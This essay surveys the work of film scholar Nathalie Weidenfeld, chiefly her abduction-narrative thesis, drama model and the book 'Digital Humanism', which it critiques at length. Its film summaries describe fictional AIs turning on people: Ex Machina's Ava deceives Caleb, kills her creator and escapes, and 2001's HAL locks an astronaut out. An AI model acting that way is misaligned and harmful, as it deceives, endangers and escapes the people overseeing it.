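# Nathalie Weidenfeld: film scholar, novelist and co-author of "Digital Humanism"

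## Training in American studies and film theory

Nathalie Weidenfeld (born 1970) is a French-born writer and film scholar in Munich. She is best known for *Digitaler Humanismus* (2018), a book on the ethics of artificial intelligence that she wrote with the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin. Many of its examples come from science-fiction films. Digital humanism is the view that digital technology should serve human purposes and that responsibility stays with people, because machines are tools and not persons. Weidenfeld and Nida-Rümelin contrast it with transhumanism, a movement to use technology to take people beyond their present biological limits. Weidenfeld came to these questions through studying stories, first Americans' accounts of alien abduction and then narrative film.

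### Education and teaching

Weidenfeld, a native of Metz in eastern France, studied acting at the Lee Strasberg Institute in New York in 1989 and worked as an assistant film editor from 1993 to 1995. From 1996 to 2000 she studied American literature and cultural history, along with comparative literature, at the Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU) in Munich. She worked as a script reader and author from 2000 to 2008, and received her doctorate from the Free University of Berlin in 2005. In 2009 she joined LMU's institute of theatre studies as a research associate. Most of these dates come from the author's note to the e-book of *Das Drama der Identität im Film* (2015), her study of film narrative.

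TU Wien's short profile, *Nathalie Weidenfeld*, lists a doctorate in American cultural history, several years in the United States, and teaching in creative writing and film studies at Munich. It places her childhood in both France and Germany, whereas the bookseller Bookbot's page, *Nathalie Weidenfeld*, describes a bilingual childhood in Germany and some early work in theatre and modelling. Apart from the year 1989, the three biographies give no dates for the American stay, and none includes a course title or an end date for the Munich post.

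Weidenfeld trained as an actor, helped edit films and read scripts before she wrote about cinema as a scholar. This earlier work has some bearing on her theory, as the model she eventually proposed looks much like a script reader's checklist.

### Alien abduction as Puritan culture

Weidenfeld published the dissertation in 2007 as *Entführt von Außerirdischen* ("Abducted by Aliens"), and a revised second edition followed. It examines alien abduction stories, which have a fairly fixed plot. According to Östling's *Cosmic Kidnapping* (2026), the captors strike at night, when the victim is in bed or on the road, and a terrifying ordeal follows. Such stories gained ground among UFO enthusiasts from the mid-1960s and peaked in the 1980s and 1990s. Aliens also appeared on American T-shirts, in soap operas and in children's books, and Weidenfeld wanted to know why they had become so popular in the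 United States in particular.

Her answer begins with the captivity narrative, a seventeenth-century American genre about Puritan settlers abducted by Native Americans. Mary Rowlandson, a minister's wife in Massachusetts, wrote the best-known example, published in 1682, in which she treated her weeks as a prisoner as a trial sent by God. The genre portrays the captors as bloodthirsty and demonic. In the nineteenth century, the figure of the noble Indian became popular alongside that of the savage, and New Age culture later portrayed the noble Indian as spiritually and morally superior.

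Weidenfeld explains the pairing by primitivism, the habit of picturing an outsider as either a savage or a pure soul, so that a society can project its fears and wishes onto that figure. She takes the idea from the literary scholar Marianna Torgovnick. A society can use real people for this purpose, but it can also make somebody up, and in the 1980s, on her account, Americans did so with the alien. The alien inherited both of the older roles. Some are evil and bloodthirsty, others good and spiritually far advanced. An invented outsider has one convenience that Native Americans never offered, since no actual alien will come forward to contradict the picture. (Weidenfeld later carried the scheme over to robots.)

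According to the publisher's summary of the first edition, which Bookbot reproduces, abduction stories arose at the same time as the New Christian Right, the political movement of conservative American Protestants, and resemble Puritan religious rhetoric at many points. Weidenfeld reads them as expressing a longing for spirituality. The abductee wants to merge with a higher being but fears falling under its control and losing their identity. She also sees a paranoid mindset, full of desire for "truth" and "clarity" that the stories never satisfy. The revised edition also covers conspiracy theories, devices borrowed from sensationalist literature, and the way the stories turn anxieties about a multicultural society into fiction.

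The double image of the outsider is the stronger half of this argument, because it explains why the same culture produced both monstrous and saintly aliens, which a simple theory of fear does not. The link to the New Christian Right is looser. That movement organised in the late 1970s, when the abduction stories were at their peak by Östling's dating, but more than a decade after they began. A shared plot is also weak evidence that one kind of story descends from another. European folklore has its own tales of fairies carrying people off, and Hövelmann (2010), in *Akademische Abschlussarbeiten zu Themen der Anomalistik, 2000-2010*, a bibliography of theses on paranormal subjects, lists a 2003 master's thesis that compares fairy stories with stories of extraterrestrials. If the motif is that old and widespread, Puritanism may explain the tale's American features better than its origin.

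The German case poses a similar problem for Weidenfeld's argument. The German sociologist Schetsche (2004) records that translations of American abduction books reached German readers in the mid-1990s, that German authors were writing their own from 1994, and that Germans were publishing accounts of their own abductions from 1996. Few if any of these people had Puritan ancestors. Weidenfeld could reply that they had imported an American form, and the wave of translations makes that plausible. Schetsche starts from the people who report an abduction, for whom the experience is subjectively real, and calls the whole a "phantom phenomenon", at once individual and collective, fictitious and real. Weidenfeld studies the story, so it makes little difference to her whether any given narrator is sincere.

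She was working in a busy field. Hövelmann's bibliography lists nearly 150 theses from the decade, including a history of alien abduction from New York University, a semiotic study from Oldenburg and a Kansas dissertation on race, biology and colonialism in American abduction narratives, which, judging by its title, is closest to her theme. Weidenfeld's own thesis is not listed, but Hövelmann did not aim for completeness. One thesis that comes close to illustrating her argument is a biblical study from an American school of ministry on whether abductions are among the deceptions of the end times.

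### Does every film have three acts?

Her second scholarly book, *Das Drama der Identität im Film*, is about form. In it, Weidenfeld argues that the sharp division between classical and non-classical films rests on a category mistake. Screenwriting experts and film scholars had for some years been announcing the end of classical, "Aristotelian" drama in the cinema. In the usual account, a Hollywood film has a hero with a clear character and follows fixed rules, while the hero of a European art film is vague and drifts. Weidenfeld thinks one model can describe both. She argues that every film implicitly contains three acts, and that an art film simply leaves larger gaps in them.

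The argument here depends on whether the three acts are supposed to be in a film's story or in its presentation. Film scholars, following the Russian formalist critics of the early twentieth century, call the events in their causal and chronological order the fabula, and the presentation of those events on the screen the syuzhet. In "Memento", Leonard, who cannot form new memories, hunts the man he blames for his wife's death, and the film shows much of the hunt in reverse. The reversed sequence belongs to the syuzhet, and viewers have to piece together the fabula, the hunt as it unfolded from day to day, for themselves. The American film scholar David Bordwell gave the two terms their standard modern use.

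Weidenfeld holds that the fabula, the underlying story, is already dramatic. She opposes the view, which she calls structuralist in one place and formalist in another, that dramatic construction belongs only to the syuzhet, the way the story is presented. On that view, the fabula is material that a director may or may not arrange as a drama. If Weidenfeld is right, a director who scrambles or thins out the presentation is still making a drama, and the audience of an art film is still following a story with a beginning, a crisis and an outcome, even though some of it is not shown.

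She supports this with the American philosopher Nelson Goodman's idea of "exemplification", the way a sample refers to some of its own properties. A tailor's swatch, for example, refers to its colour and weave but not to its size. Weidenfeld takes from Goodman the principle that a work of art can represent a property only if the work itself possesses it, whether elliptically or metaphorically. She sees no reason why "being dramatically structured" should not be such a property. If it is, she concludes, the syuzhet and the fabula it represents must both be dramatically structured.

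This is the weakest part of the book's theory. As she states it, the principle is that a film that represents a drama must itself be dramatic. Her thesis about art films needs the reverse inference, from the work to the story behind it, but a film can be very tightly arranged even though its events, told in order, amount to little. Goodman also distinguished exemplification from depiction. For example, a small grey photograph can depict a large red barn.

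The argument therefore depends heavily on the word "elliptically". If a film can have a dramatic structure while omitting most of it, even a very loose film may qualify. But then someone has to supply the missing parts, and a formalist can reply that the drama comes from the viewer. That reply would fit Bordwell's view that viewers build the fabula using patterns learned from other films. No formalist critic seems to have addressed the argument in print.

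### The model and its seven films

Weidenfeld calls her tool the "drama model". The chapter headings of *Das Drama der Identität im Film* (2012) list its stages in order. The film opens on a status quo ante. One motivating moment leads to the first turning point, and a second leads to the midpoint. After the second half of the second act, a third leads to the second turning point and a fourth to the climax of the third act, which leaves a status quo post. Much of this is familiar from screenwriting manuals, and Weidenfeld discusses several manual writers, including Syd Field and Robert McKee. The four motivating moments stand out because each comes just before a major turn, and Weidenfeld seems to use them to ask what moved the character at that point.

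She applies the scheme to single strands of a film, each of which she treats as a "drama" belonging to a particular character. In her analyses the seven films break down like this:

| Film | Type, in her description | Dramas she identifies |
|---|---|---|
| "The Matrix" | Hollywood blockbuster | Neo's awakening, political thriller and father drama; Trinity's love |
| "Gattaca" | Hollywood blockbuster | Vincent's homoerotic love, heteroerotic love, political liberation and father drama; Irene's love; Anton's brother drama |
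| "Memento" | Post-classical film | Leonard's identity |
| "Breathless" | Classic art film | Michel's love; Patricia's coming of age |
| "8½" | Classic art film | Guido's self-determination, love and spiritual redemption |
| "Antichrist" | Recent art film | The man's initiation; the woman's initiation |
| "Spring, Summer, Fall, Winter... and Spring" | Korean film | None named; the analysis goes season by season |

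The two Hollywood films account for ten of the eighteen named dramas. Weidenfeld can attribute this to the larger gaps in the other films, but it fits about as well with the older view that art films contain less drama. For the Korean film, she follows the director's division into seasons.

A chapter of the book answers three objections: that schemes produce predictable findings, that they spoil the effect of a work of art and the pleasure of taking part in it, and that films are aesthetic objects whose purpose is not to communicate content. The first is the most serious, because once a missing act counts as a gap, it is hard to imagine a film that would prove the thesis wrong. This makes the thesis close to a definition when it is applied to all films, though it can still be useful as a working tool. Weidenfeld mostly recommends it as a tool, for what it can reveal in films that critics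 have too quickly labelled undramatic.

### Homo agens and homo performans

The other half of the theory is about people and matters more for her later work. Weidenfeld describes two ideal types of film character. Homo agens is self-determined, responds to good reasons and therefore acts responsibly. Homo performans cannot step back from himself. His actions may each have a motive, but they do not form a coherent whole, because no reasons persist over time and across situations to connect them. The stress on lasting reasons is close to the philosophy of Nida-Rümelin, her co-author, and Weidenfeld herself says the two types correspond to opposed pictures of the human being in philosophy.

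No character belongs wholly to one type, and each is in constant tension between the two. Weidenfeld therefore treats the Hollywood hero and the drifter of the art film, traditionally contrasted, as mixtures of both types.

"The Matrix" shows how the types and the stations fit together. In one application of her scheme to Neo's awakening, the status quo ante is his life as an office programmer who sells illegal software at night and vaguely senses that something is wrong with the world. Messages on his screen and a meeting with the hacker Trinity give him a motive to look further. At the first turning point he swallows the red pill and discovers that his world is a simulation run by machines. Around the midpoint the Oracle, a prophetess, lets him believe that he is not the saviour his friends take him for. He still goes back for his captured mentor Morpheus, which makes a good second turning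 point. In the climax he dies, revives and defeats the agents who guard the simulation, and in the status quo post he tells the machines that he will show people the truth.

The rescue shows homo agens most clearly. Until then, others have mostly steered Neo, by telephone, by prophecy and by the offer of a pill. Now he has been told that he is nobody special and that the attempt may kill him, but he goes because he thinks he owes it to Morpheus, a reason he could defend to anyone. In the opening scenes, he oversleeps, takes a scolding from his boss and follows a stranger's tattoo to a nightclub. He has motives for these actions, but nothing connects them.

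"Breathless", Jean-Luc Godard's film about a petty criminal on the run in Paris, is the harder test. Michel has shot a policeman and wants Patricia, an American student, to escape with him to Italy. She hides him, sleeps with him, and then telephones the police. She explains that she could not have treated him so badly if she loved him. Michel is too tired to run, and the police shoot him in the street. Patricia has a motive for each step, but it is hard to name one reason that connects them all. Weidenfeld titles this strand Patricia's "coming-of-age" as homo performans. The phrase is surprising because Weidenfeld's definitions associate responsibility and self-determination with homo agens, so one would expect growing up to make her homo agens. The three-act scheme still fits Patricia as well as it fits Neo.

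## Novels, popular nonfiction and the partnership with Julian Nida-Rümelin

Ten years before she published her theory of homo performans, Weidenfeld wrote *Die Orangenprinzessin* ("The Orange Princess"), a novel about a young woman who fits that theory. Candida, the heroine, is twenty-four, the daughter of a famous singer and a successful manager, and so weighed down by her parents' expectations that she has little sense of a life of her own. She would like to be a vet, but she earns her money with small television parts until she lands the lead in a series. The series becomes a huge hit, and a perfume company makes her the face of a scent called "Just you".

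The name is a good joke, because Candida hardly knows who that would be. In the summary on Bookbot, she is a perfect *Folie*, German for a transparent sheet or a backdrop. She resembles the aliens in Weidenfeld's dissertation, onto whom a society projects its own wishes. Candida has a motive for each part she accepts, but her one lasting reason for acting, the wish to work with animals, has no influence on what she does.

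### Family stories and a parenting guide

The family books are lighter. *Der Tag, an dem Mama die Krise kriegte* ("The Day Mum Lost It") collects illustrated stories about six-year-old Leonie and her family. Her mother buys organic nut cake that nobody will eat for children's birthday parties. Her little sister does not speak but is a kung fu master. Her father, who may be partly based on Weidenfeld's husband, Nida-Rümelin, reads Plato and is convinced that only sparse Christmas trees are beautiful. Much of the comedy comes from the children not sharing the adults' principles.

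Weidenfeld's parenting guide, whose title translates as "Why Swedish Parents Are in a Good Mood and Ethiopian Children Are Helpful", collects 99 tips from 33 countries, including a Japanese secret for well-rested children and a Buddhist way of handling sullen teenagers. A reader of her dissertation might question this approach, because the wise foreigner who can cure what is wrong at home is one half of what she had called primitivism. She would answer that experienced mothers vouched for the tips.

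Bookbot gives no year for the family stories or the parenting guide, and lists only the title of *Einhundert Arten, den Mond zu sehen* ("A Hundred Ways of Seeing the Moon"). The stories probably date from 2014 or later, since the publisher recommends them to fans of *Das Pubertier*, a bestseller of that year. The dates and publishers below for the joint books come mainly from her husband's list of his own works, Nida-Rümelin (2025), *Schriftenverzeichnis Prof. Dr. Dr. h. c. Julian Nida-Rümelin*. The novel's date comes from a paperback listed on Bookbot, which may not be the first edition.

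| Year | Book | Publisher | Written with Nida-Rümelin? | Later editions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | *Die Orangenprinzessin* | Heyne | No | |
| 2012 | *Der Sokrates-Club* | Knaus | Yes | btb paperback, 2014 |
| 2018 | *Digitaler Humanismus* | Piper | Yes | Italian, FrancoAngeli, 2019; also in English |
| 2021 | *Die Realität des Risikos* | Piper | Yes | |
| 2022 | *Erotischer Humanismus* | Piper | Yes | Italian, FrancoAngeli, 2025 |

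### Julian Nida-Rümelin

Nida-Rümelin, born in 1954, was well known in Germany before the couple wrote anything together. He studied philosophy, physics, mathematics and political science, and wrote his doctoral thesis, on decision theory and ethics, under the philosopher of science Wolfgang Stegmüller. In his next major work, a critique of consequentialism, he rejected the idea that it is always rational to choose the action with the best consequences. According to the biography on the retailer jpc's site, he held a chair of philosophy at Göttingen from 1993 to 2003 and one of political theory and philosophy at Munich from 2004.

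Nida-Rümelin was head of culture for the city of Munich from 1998 to 2000, and in 2001 and 2002 he was Germany's state minister for culture under Chancellor Gerhard Schröder. Huber (2005) points out in *„Über menschliche Freiheit“. Kritische Bemerkungen zu Julian Nida-Rümelins Essaysammlung* that the federal post was an attempt at reform, because culture and education had been the responsibility of the German states. In 2020 Nida-Rümelin joined the German Ethics Council, which advises on ethical questions in science and society.

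### Philosophy with children

The couple's first joint book, *Der Sokrates-Club*, grew out of a discussion circle at their home. Their two daughters kept asking what is fair or what it means to know something, so the couple invited other children to talk about such questions, and later took the club to schools and public events. The book contains condensed versions of these conversations, each followed by an outline of the philosophy for adults who want to hold such conversations themselves. The topics include truth, responsibility, animals, justice, personal identity and happiness.

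Their main claim is that children can reason logically, which they say a surprising number of developmental psychologists had denied. The argument is an analogy with grammar. Native speakers know the rules of their language even if they cannot state them, because they can tell when a sentence breaks one. Similarly, small children can tell whether two statements contradict each other. If they could not, they would be unable to find their way around the world until about the age of twelve, when they start to become able to state logical criteria.

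This shows that children use logic, but philosophy also requires people to talk about their reasons, and the conversations are better evidence of that than the analogy. At a Munich primary school, Nida-Rümelin asked some fifty pupils when a person knows something. One boy was sure he knew his own age because he had been there to count the years. His neighbour objected that babies cannot count. A girl suggested looking at the birth certificate, and another boy replied that somebody might have written the wrong thing on it. Nida-Rümelin then asked whether a man who says he knows next Sunday's lottery numbers, and goes on to win, really knew them. A few children thought so, but most did not. The majority had arrived at the old distinction between knowledge and a belief that happens to be true, though an expert had chosen the questions.

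The authors compare their role to that of Socrates, who likened himself to a midwife helping others bring out their own ideas. They correct mistakes and don't consider this disrespectful. They also want philosophy to have a bigger place in German schools, where it serves mainly as a substitute for religious education.

Two passages connect the book with the rest of Weidenfeld's work. In the first, Weidenfeld and Nida-Rümelin observe that children act coherently over short periods but struggle to do so over long ones. Children know this, so they want someone to look after them. An adult who never got past this stage would look a lot like homo performans. In the second, the authors hope that philosophical conversation will help children to overcome animism, the attribution of a mind to things that have none, as when a child thinks the wind is wicked. They write that a realistic view of the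 world requires separating beings that have intentions from things that do not. Six years later, in *Digitaler Humanismus*, they made much the same point to adults about computers.

### Risk and the pandemic

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld (2021) wrote *Die Realität des Risikos* ("The Reality of Risk") during the Covid-19 pandemic. He had studied risk for decades, while she, by her own account, preferred not to think about it. They insist that risk is real and not a social construct, contrary to a view they consider widespread in the social sciences and cultural studies. Fear alone does not make a risk. German spiders, for example, are harmless even to a person who is terrified of them.

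Risk, in their account, is a possible harm that people can influence through their actions. It has two components, the size of the harm and its probability, and each is partly subjective. Losing a thousand euros is a disaster for one person and an irritation for another. Probabilities should follow recorded frequencies where good records exist. Otherwise people have to estimate, but their estimates must still obey the basic rules of probability, such as that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to one. To act rationally, a society needs a range within which most people's judgements fall, not agreement on exact figures.

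The central moral argument is about how risks are distributed. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld hold that nobody may impose additional risks on some individuals in order to protect others, because this would treat those individuals as mere instruments. Suppose one policy exposes a million people to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, and another exposes a hundred people to a 1 in 10 chance. Each can be expected to cause ten deaths, so anyone who only counts deaths must be indifferent between them, but Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld are not. Their objection applies Nida-Rümelin's older case against consequentialism.

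They are also wary of raw death counts. The figures they use put the death toll of the 2003 European heatwave at between 40,000 and 75,000. But in France, mortality was then slightly lower for a period, which they take as a sign that many of the victims would have died within days, weeks or months anyway. They stress that this does not make the deaths trivial, but they think a rational assessment of risk must distinguish between losing four weeks of life and losing forty years.

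Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld are less convincing when they criticize the epidemiologist Shakoor Hajat, who had calculated that heat deaths in Britain could triple as the climate warms. They call this kind of reasoning a fallacy because people in southern Italy live longer than people in northern Germany, although southern Italy is seven degrees warmer on average. But Hajat's forecast, as they report it, was about deaths from heat, not life expectancy. The two regions also differ in many ways besides the weather, including how people's houses and habits have adapted to it.

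The last chapters apply the theory to Covid-19. Instead of general restrictions, the authors propose containment combined with risk stratification, which means adjusting protection to each group's level of risk. In her foreword, Weidenfeld is more concerned with the tone of the German debate. She recalls watching a video by the physician Wolfgang Wodarg, who thought the new virus was not much more dangerous than seasonal flu. She says that he was wrong and that there were plenty of cranks among the critics of government policy, but it bothers her that people then treated every critic as a crank. The couple returned to this in an essay on judgement and the longing for conformity in times of crisis, published in *Risikokompetenz* (2022), an issue of a magazine from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education.

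The satirist Leo Fischer was not persuaded and parodied the couple in *Da läuft riskmäßig was aus dem Ruder* (2021), a column for the left-wing weekly Jungle World. He invents a visit to their home beside an active volcano, where they keep a cobra and decide to write about freedom when a theatre cancels their seats of honour. In the parody, the moral of the film "Armageddon", in which Bruce Willis's character dies to save the world, is that pensioners should follow his example.

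The joke gets the argument backwards, because the authors' rule forbids sacrificing some people for others. But it does expose a weakness. A government that lifts restrictions also shifts risk from the healthy people who regain their freedom to the frail people they may infect. The rule against imposing risks therefore counts against a careless reopening as well as a lockdown, and stratification satisfies it only if it actually protects the frail.

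### Relations between the sexes

In *Erotischer Humanismus* the couple discuss #MeToo, catcalling, quotas and gender identity. They start from the principle that people are responsible for their actions and owe one another recognition and respect. They therefore conclude that adults should shape their own erotic lives, with as little regulation by employers and the state as possible. They do not dispute that conventions can be useful, but they worry that heavy rules, for instance about relationships at work, take responsibility away from the people involved.

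The theologian and ethicist Bernhard Koch gives the most detailed response in his review of *Erotischer Humanismus* (Koch 2023). He reports that Weidenfeld and Nida-Rümelin think the #MeToo debate has often reduced complicated situations to a simple melodrama. They argue that presenting women as defenceless victims does many of them an injustice, and that calling someone a "survivor" after a crude advance can sound like mockery to victims of rape. Koch finds this consistent with their humanism.

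On equality at work, they define discrimination as a disadvantage that someone suffers because of being female or male. They argue that an unequal share of jobs does not prove discrimination in this sense, since women and men may want different careers, and they therefore oppose general quotas. They attribute part of the pay gap to the unjustifiably low wages of social work compared with management or technology. This leaves open whether those low wages count as discrimination. If employers pay badly for care because women have traditionally done it, the low wage is itself a disadvantage connected with sex, even though no employer singles out an individual woman.

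They also see a paradox in the idea that gender is socially constructed. If it were, they argue, nobody could feel that they were in the wrong body, and people could simply change their practices instead of seeking medical treatment. A constructivist could reply that something social in origin can still be beyond a person's control. People learn their first language from others, for example, but cannot decide as adults to stop understanding it. Their practical proposal, which does not depend on the paradox, is to remove gender identity from law and politics altogether, so that public authorities treat it as they should treat skin colour, as irrelevant to equal citizenship.

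Koch calls the book interesting and readable, but his main criticism is that the authors speak more for the active and powerful than for the vulnerable and wounded. He argues that not everybody is attractive, charming or open to flirting, and that a free market in relationships can be cruel. The authors praise ambiguity as a "merciful practice", but Koch replies that it is often painful for the weaker party. He wants norms that correct for bad luck in relationships, much as the welfare state does elsewhere.

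The Italian edition had a warmer reception. In *Umanesimo erotico ma sempre rispettando le relazioni di genere*, a newspaper review from July 2025, Peluso welcomes the idea that desire gives people positive access to the world and does not threaten dignity. She adds that changing how people behave will take patient education in schools and families. Her review is mostly descriptive and does not address the question of power that troubled Koch.

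### Who wrote what

The couple have described their division of work most exactly for *Der Sokrates-Club*. Weidenfeld had the idea, Nida-Rümelin led the conversations, she recorded and evaluated them, and he wrote the philosophical sections. They say they shortened the dialogues but made nothing up. The scenes still include the kind of detail found in novels, such as the stone angel in the school corridor wearing lost hats and scarves.

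In her foreword to the risk book, Weidenfeld explains that, as in *Digitaler Humanismus*, she added concrete film examples to the more abstract reasoning to make the book easier to understand and bring out the cultural side of the subject. The publisher's summary likewise credits Nida-Rümelin with the philosophy and her with the examples from culture and film. The bookseller genialokal describes her as the "co-writer in this project" on its page for the English edition of *Digitaler Humanismus*, and says that each chapter opens with a film scene that illustrates a philosophical problem.

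This can make her contribution seem decorative, and sometimes it is. The introduction to *Die Realität des Risikos* begins with scenes from three disaster films, including "Pandora", in which the director of a damaged Korean nuclear plant refuses to raise the alarm. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld then remark that real crises mostly go as they do in films. But such films are weak evidence of how governments behave, because their plots usually need an official who ignores the warnings.

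But an example can also be part of the argument. The first chapter opens with the mountaineer Reinhold Messner's account of a climb in the Dolomites that nearly killed him. He writes that once he and his partner were down, they had escaped the risks, but the dangers remained on the mountain. Ice and falling rock are dangers whether or not anyone climbs, and they become risks only when someone does. The book's definition depends on this distinction, which Messner's story makes clearer than the definition does.

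Beyond this, it is hard to tell who contributed what. The forewords do not attribute individual chapters of the risk book to either writer, and the published descriptions of *Erotischer Humanismus* credit its arguments to both. The complaint about melodrama sounds like a film scholar's, and the idea that people author their own lives is typical of Nida-Rümelin, but after years of working together either of them could have written both. Nida-Rümelin's list of publications names Weidenfeld as co-author of three of the four joint books but omits her from the entry for *Die Realität des Risikos*, presumably by oversight, since her name is on the book.

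The same list includes several shorter pieces by the couple. One from 2020 is titled "Crew entbehrlich" ("crew expendable"), with the subtitle "Economic rationality as a software program". The phrase comes from the film "Alien", where a secret order puts the capture of a monster above the lives of the people on board.

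## The argument of "Digital Humanism"

The order from "Alien" also heads a chapter of the couple's book on AI. *Digitaler Humanismus* has a quotation above every chapter except the introduction, and most are lines from films. The open-access English edition, *Digital Humanism* (Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld 2022), drops the quotations but keeps the film scenes. A typical chapter opens with a scene, argues a philosophical question mostly without the film, and returns to the film at the end. A few chapters open differently, one with a cartoon about Facebook and another with a 2017 chat in which a program called Cleverbot told Weidenfeld that it was not real, then that it was human, and finally that it owned a Tiguan named Akira.

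The films mostly invite viewers to side with the machines, but "Digital Humanism" does not. It argues against strong AI, the thesis that software really has consciousness, makes decisions and pursues goals rather than merely simulating these. The authors expect people to look back on this thesis one day as a modern animism, a regression into childlike ways of seeing. In "Blade Runner", a lonely designer lives among mechanical toys he built as friends, and the authors cite Freud, who connected the belief in animate objects with a childhood wish for omnipotence.

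This may explain why somebody would want to believe in thinking machines, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. It also fits only one kind of believer. The afterword to "Digital Humanism" distinguishes an animist version of strong AI, common in Hollywood, from a materialist version, which holds that brains are only complex computers and that talk of minds will eventually die out. Such materialists see no souls anywhere, so "Digital Humanism" needs other arguments against them.

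### Rights for robots

In "I, Robot", set in 2035, Detective Spooner shoves a delivery robot out of his way, and it wishes him a nice day. In Steven Spielberg's "A.I.", a crowd cheers as showmen fire discarded robots from a cannon, while one robot protests that it still works perfectly.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld begin by arguing that if software were conscious, people would have to regulate its use strictly and at once, and grant it fundamental rights. They could no longer destroy it, even painlessly, or tamper with it as they pleased. But nobody lives as if this were so. People switch off computers they no longer need and take them to the dump "without shedding a tear". Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld think that anyone can claim humans and machines are indistinguishable only in a philosophy seminar, and that those who do claim it don't act on it.

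This is evidence about what people believe, but poor evidence about machines. "Digital Humanism" itself provides a counterexample when it reads Spielberg's robots as a metaphor for enslaved African Americans. Slaveholders bought and sold people with an easy conscience, and that proved nothing about the people they enslaved.

Practice has also begun to change. The authors could still write that there had been no serious initiative to give software rights because it can feel. In April 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced a research programme on the welfare of its models. That August it let some of them end persistently abusive conversations, and in November it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it had publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. The models' possible welfare was one of several reasons for these measures.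 They give machines no rights, and Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status. But it is no longer true that everybody scraps software without hesitation. Researchers on AI welfare can accept the authors' conditional, but they want to know how to act while nobody is sure whether its condition is met. The authors see no room for doubt about present machines, so they offer little guidance on that question.

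"Digital Humanism" also warns that human rights will suffer if people extend them to machines. It draws on the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit, who holds that a decent society gives nobody reason to feel humiliated, and argues that an AI can't be humiliated because it has no self-respect. This argument is sound as long as machines feel nothing. If some did have feelings, the danger to human rights would be a reason to choose their protections carefully, not to deny their feelings. The afterword allows for this by making the rights a computer deserves depend on how similar it is to a human being. A system with the inner life of a mouse, for example, might deserve protection from cruelty but not a vote.

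### Ava's feelings

A great deal therefore depends on whether machines can feel, a question "Digital Humanism" discusses through the film "Ex Machina". Caleb, a young programmer, has to test whether a robot called Ava is conscious. Her inventor, Nathan, has secretly tapped the world's phones for faces and voices, from which Ava has learned to read and produce any expression. Caleb falls in love with her and helps her escape. She kills Nathan and leaves Caleb locked in the house to starve.

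A behaviourist, who holds that mental states are nothing but patterns of behaviour, would have to say that Ava was in love for as long as she acted as if she were. "Digital Humanism" objects that dental patients feel pain even when they keep still so as not to disturb the treatment. Since pain can occur without pain behaviour, the book argues, pain is not behaviour. It adds that a behaviourist would also have to attribute feelings to Siri, the assistant on many smartphones, because Siri can sound disappointed.

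Caleb tells Ava about Mary, a thought experiment by the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she walks out and sees a blue sky, she learns something new, namely what seeing colour is like. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel made a similar point about bats. A scientist could study a bat's brain in every detail and still not know what it is like to be one. The authors conclude that a mental state is not identical with a state of a nervous system or a computer. (Jackson himself later changed his mind about Mary.)

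Even if they are right, the conclusion does not separate people from machines. A zoologist who finds only neurons in the bat would be wrong to infer that it feels nothing, and an engineer who finds only circuits in Ava would be wrong to infer the same about Ava. Mary and the bat show that an outsider can learn little about experience from a mechanism, whatever it is made of.

"Digital Humanism" accepts that brain processes realise human mental states, or at least accompany them. Chapter 3 answers the question of why circuits could not do the same by describing how people come to recognise minds. In its account, small children respond to others as beings with minds before they can speak, and their whole picture of the world grows out of this exchange, so doubting other minds would make that picture collapse. Highly evolved mammals are similar enough to people for the recognition to extend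 to them, at least roughly. The book sees no such basis for recognising digital states as mental, and it insists that even a perfect simulation of a feeling is not a feeling.

This justifies trusting that other people have minds, but it gives no reason why a machine could never have one. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld acknowledge this in chapter 20, where they consider emergentism, the view that higher-level properties such as thought are compatible with the laws of physics but do not follow from them. On this view, nobody can rule out that software-controlled systems will one day have mental states. They write that there is "no principled argument" that only biological matter can have feelings or beliefs, and note that a newborn child probably has no beliefs but certainly has some a few months later.

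Their considered position is that machines currently only simulate minds. This is much more defensible than the claim in chapter 8 that Ava, "like all AIs", will never be a reliable friend. But it requires a way to tell when a machine has a mind rather than simulating one, and they offer none. They have ruled out behaviour as a test, yet they use it to interpret the ending. They take the fact that Ava leaves two men to die without any moral qualms as proof that she has no consciousness, but some human murderers, who are conscious, have no qualms either.

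### Gödel, HAL and the Chinese room

In "2001: A Space Odyssey", the on-board computer HAL refuses to let the astronaut Dave back into the ship, and Dave cannot reason with it. Chapter 11 explains why: computers do not think at all. The authors have a mathematical argument for this and a philosophical one. The mathematical argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Kurt Gödel proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can establish every mathematical truth.
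2. People can justify truths for which there is no algorithm, because they are guided by reasons.
3. Every digital computer is a Turing machine, an idealised device that follows fixed rules step by step. This includes neural networks, since rules also govern how they learn.
4. Therefore no computer can reproduce human reasoning as a whole.

The conclusion goes against weak AI, which "Digital Humanism" takes to be the thesis that computers could in principle perform every human cognitive task, whether or not they understood anything. The afterword calls Gödel's results a "conclusive refutation" of this thesis and cites the physicist Roger Penrose, who developed a similar argument at length.

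Premise 3 is right for practical purposes, and premise 1 is right as stated above, but the authors read more into Gödel than he proved. His theorem is about one formal system at a time. For any consistent system F that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list, there is a true sentence G that F cannot prove. A stronger system can prove G, if only by adopting it as an axiom, but there will be another truth that this system cannot prove. So no single truth is out of reach of every algorithm.

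In a footnote, "Digital Humanism" mistakenly claims that some proofs are sequences of sentences that no Turing machine could produce step by step. A machine can write out all finite strings of symbols in order of length and check whether each one is a valid proof in F. If a statement has a proof, the machine will eventually find it, though this may take an impractically long time. If it has none, the search never ends, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can always tell the two cases apart.

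The crux is premise 2. To outdo F, people must know that G is true, which they can infer if they know that F is consistent. But F can also prove that G follows from F's consistency, so people would need to know independently that F never contradicts itself. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that they are unlikely to know this if F is very complicated. A system that captured all of human mathematical reasoning would be very complicated. Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than "Digital Humanism" does. He thought that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. He believed the former but did not claim that his theorem proved it.

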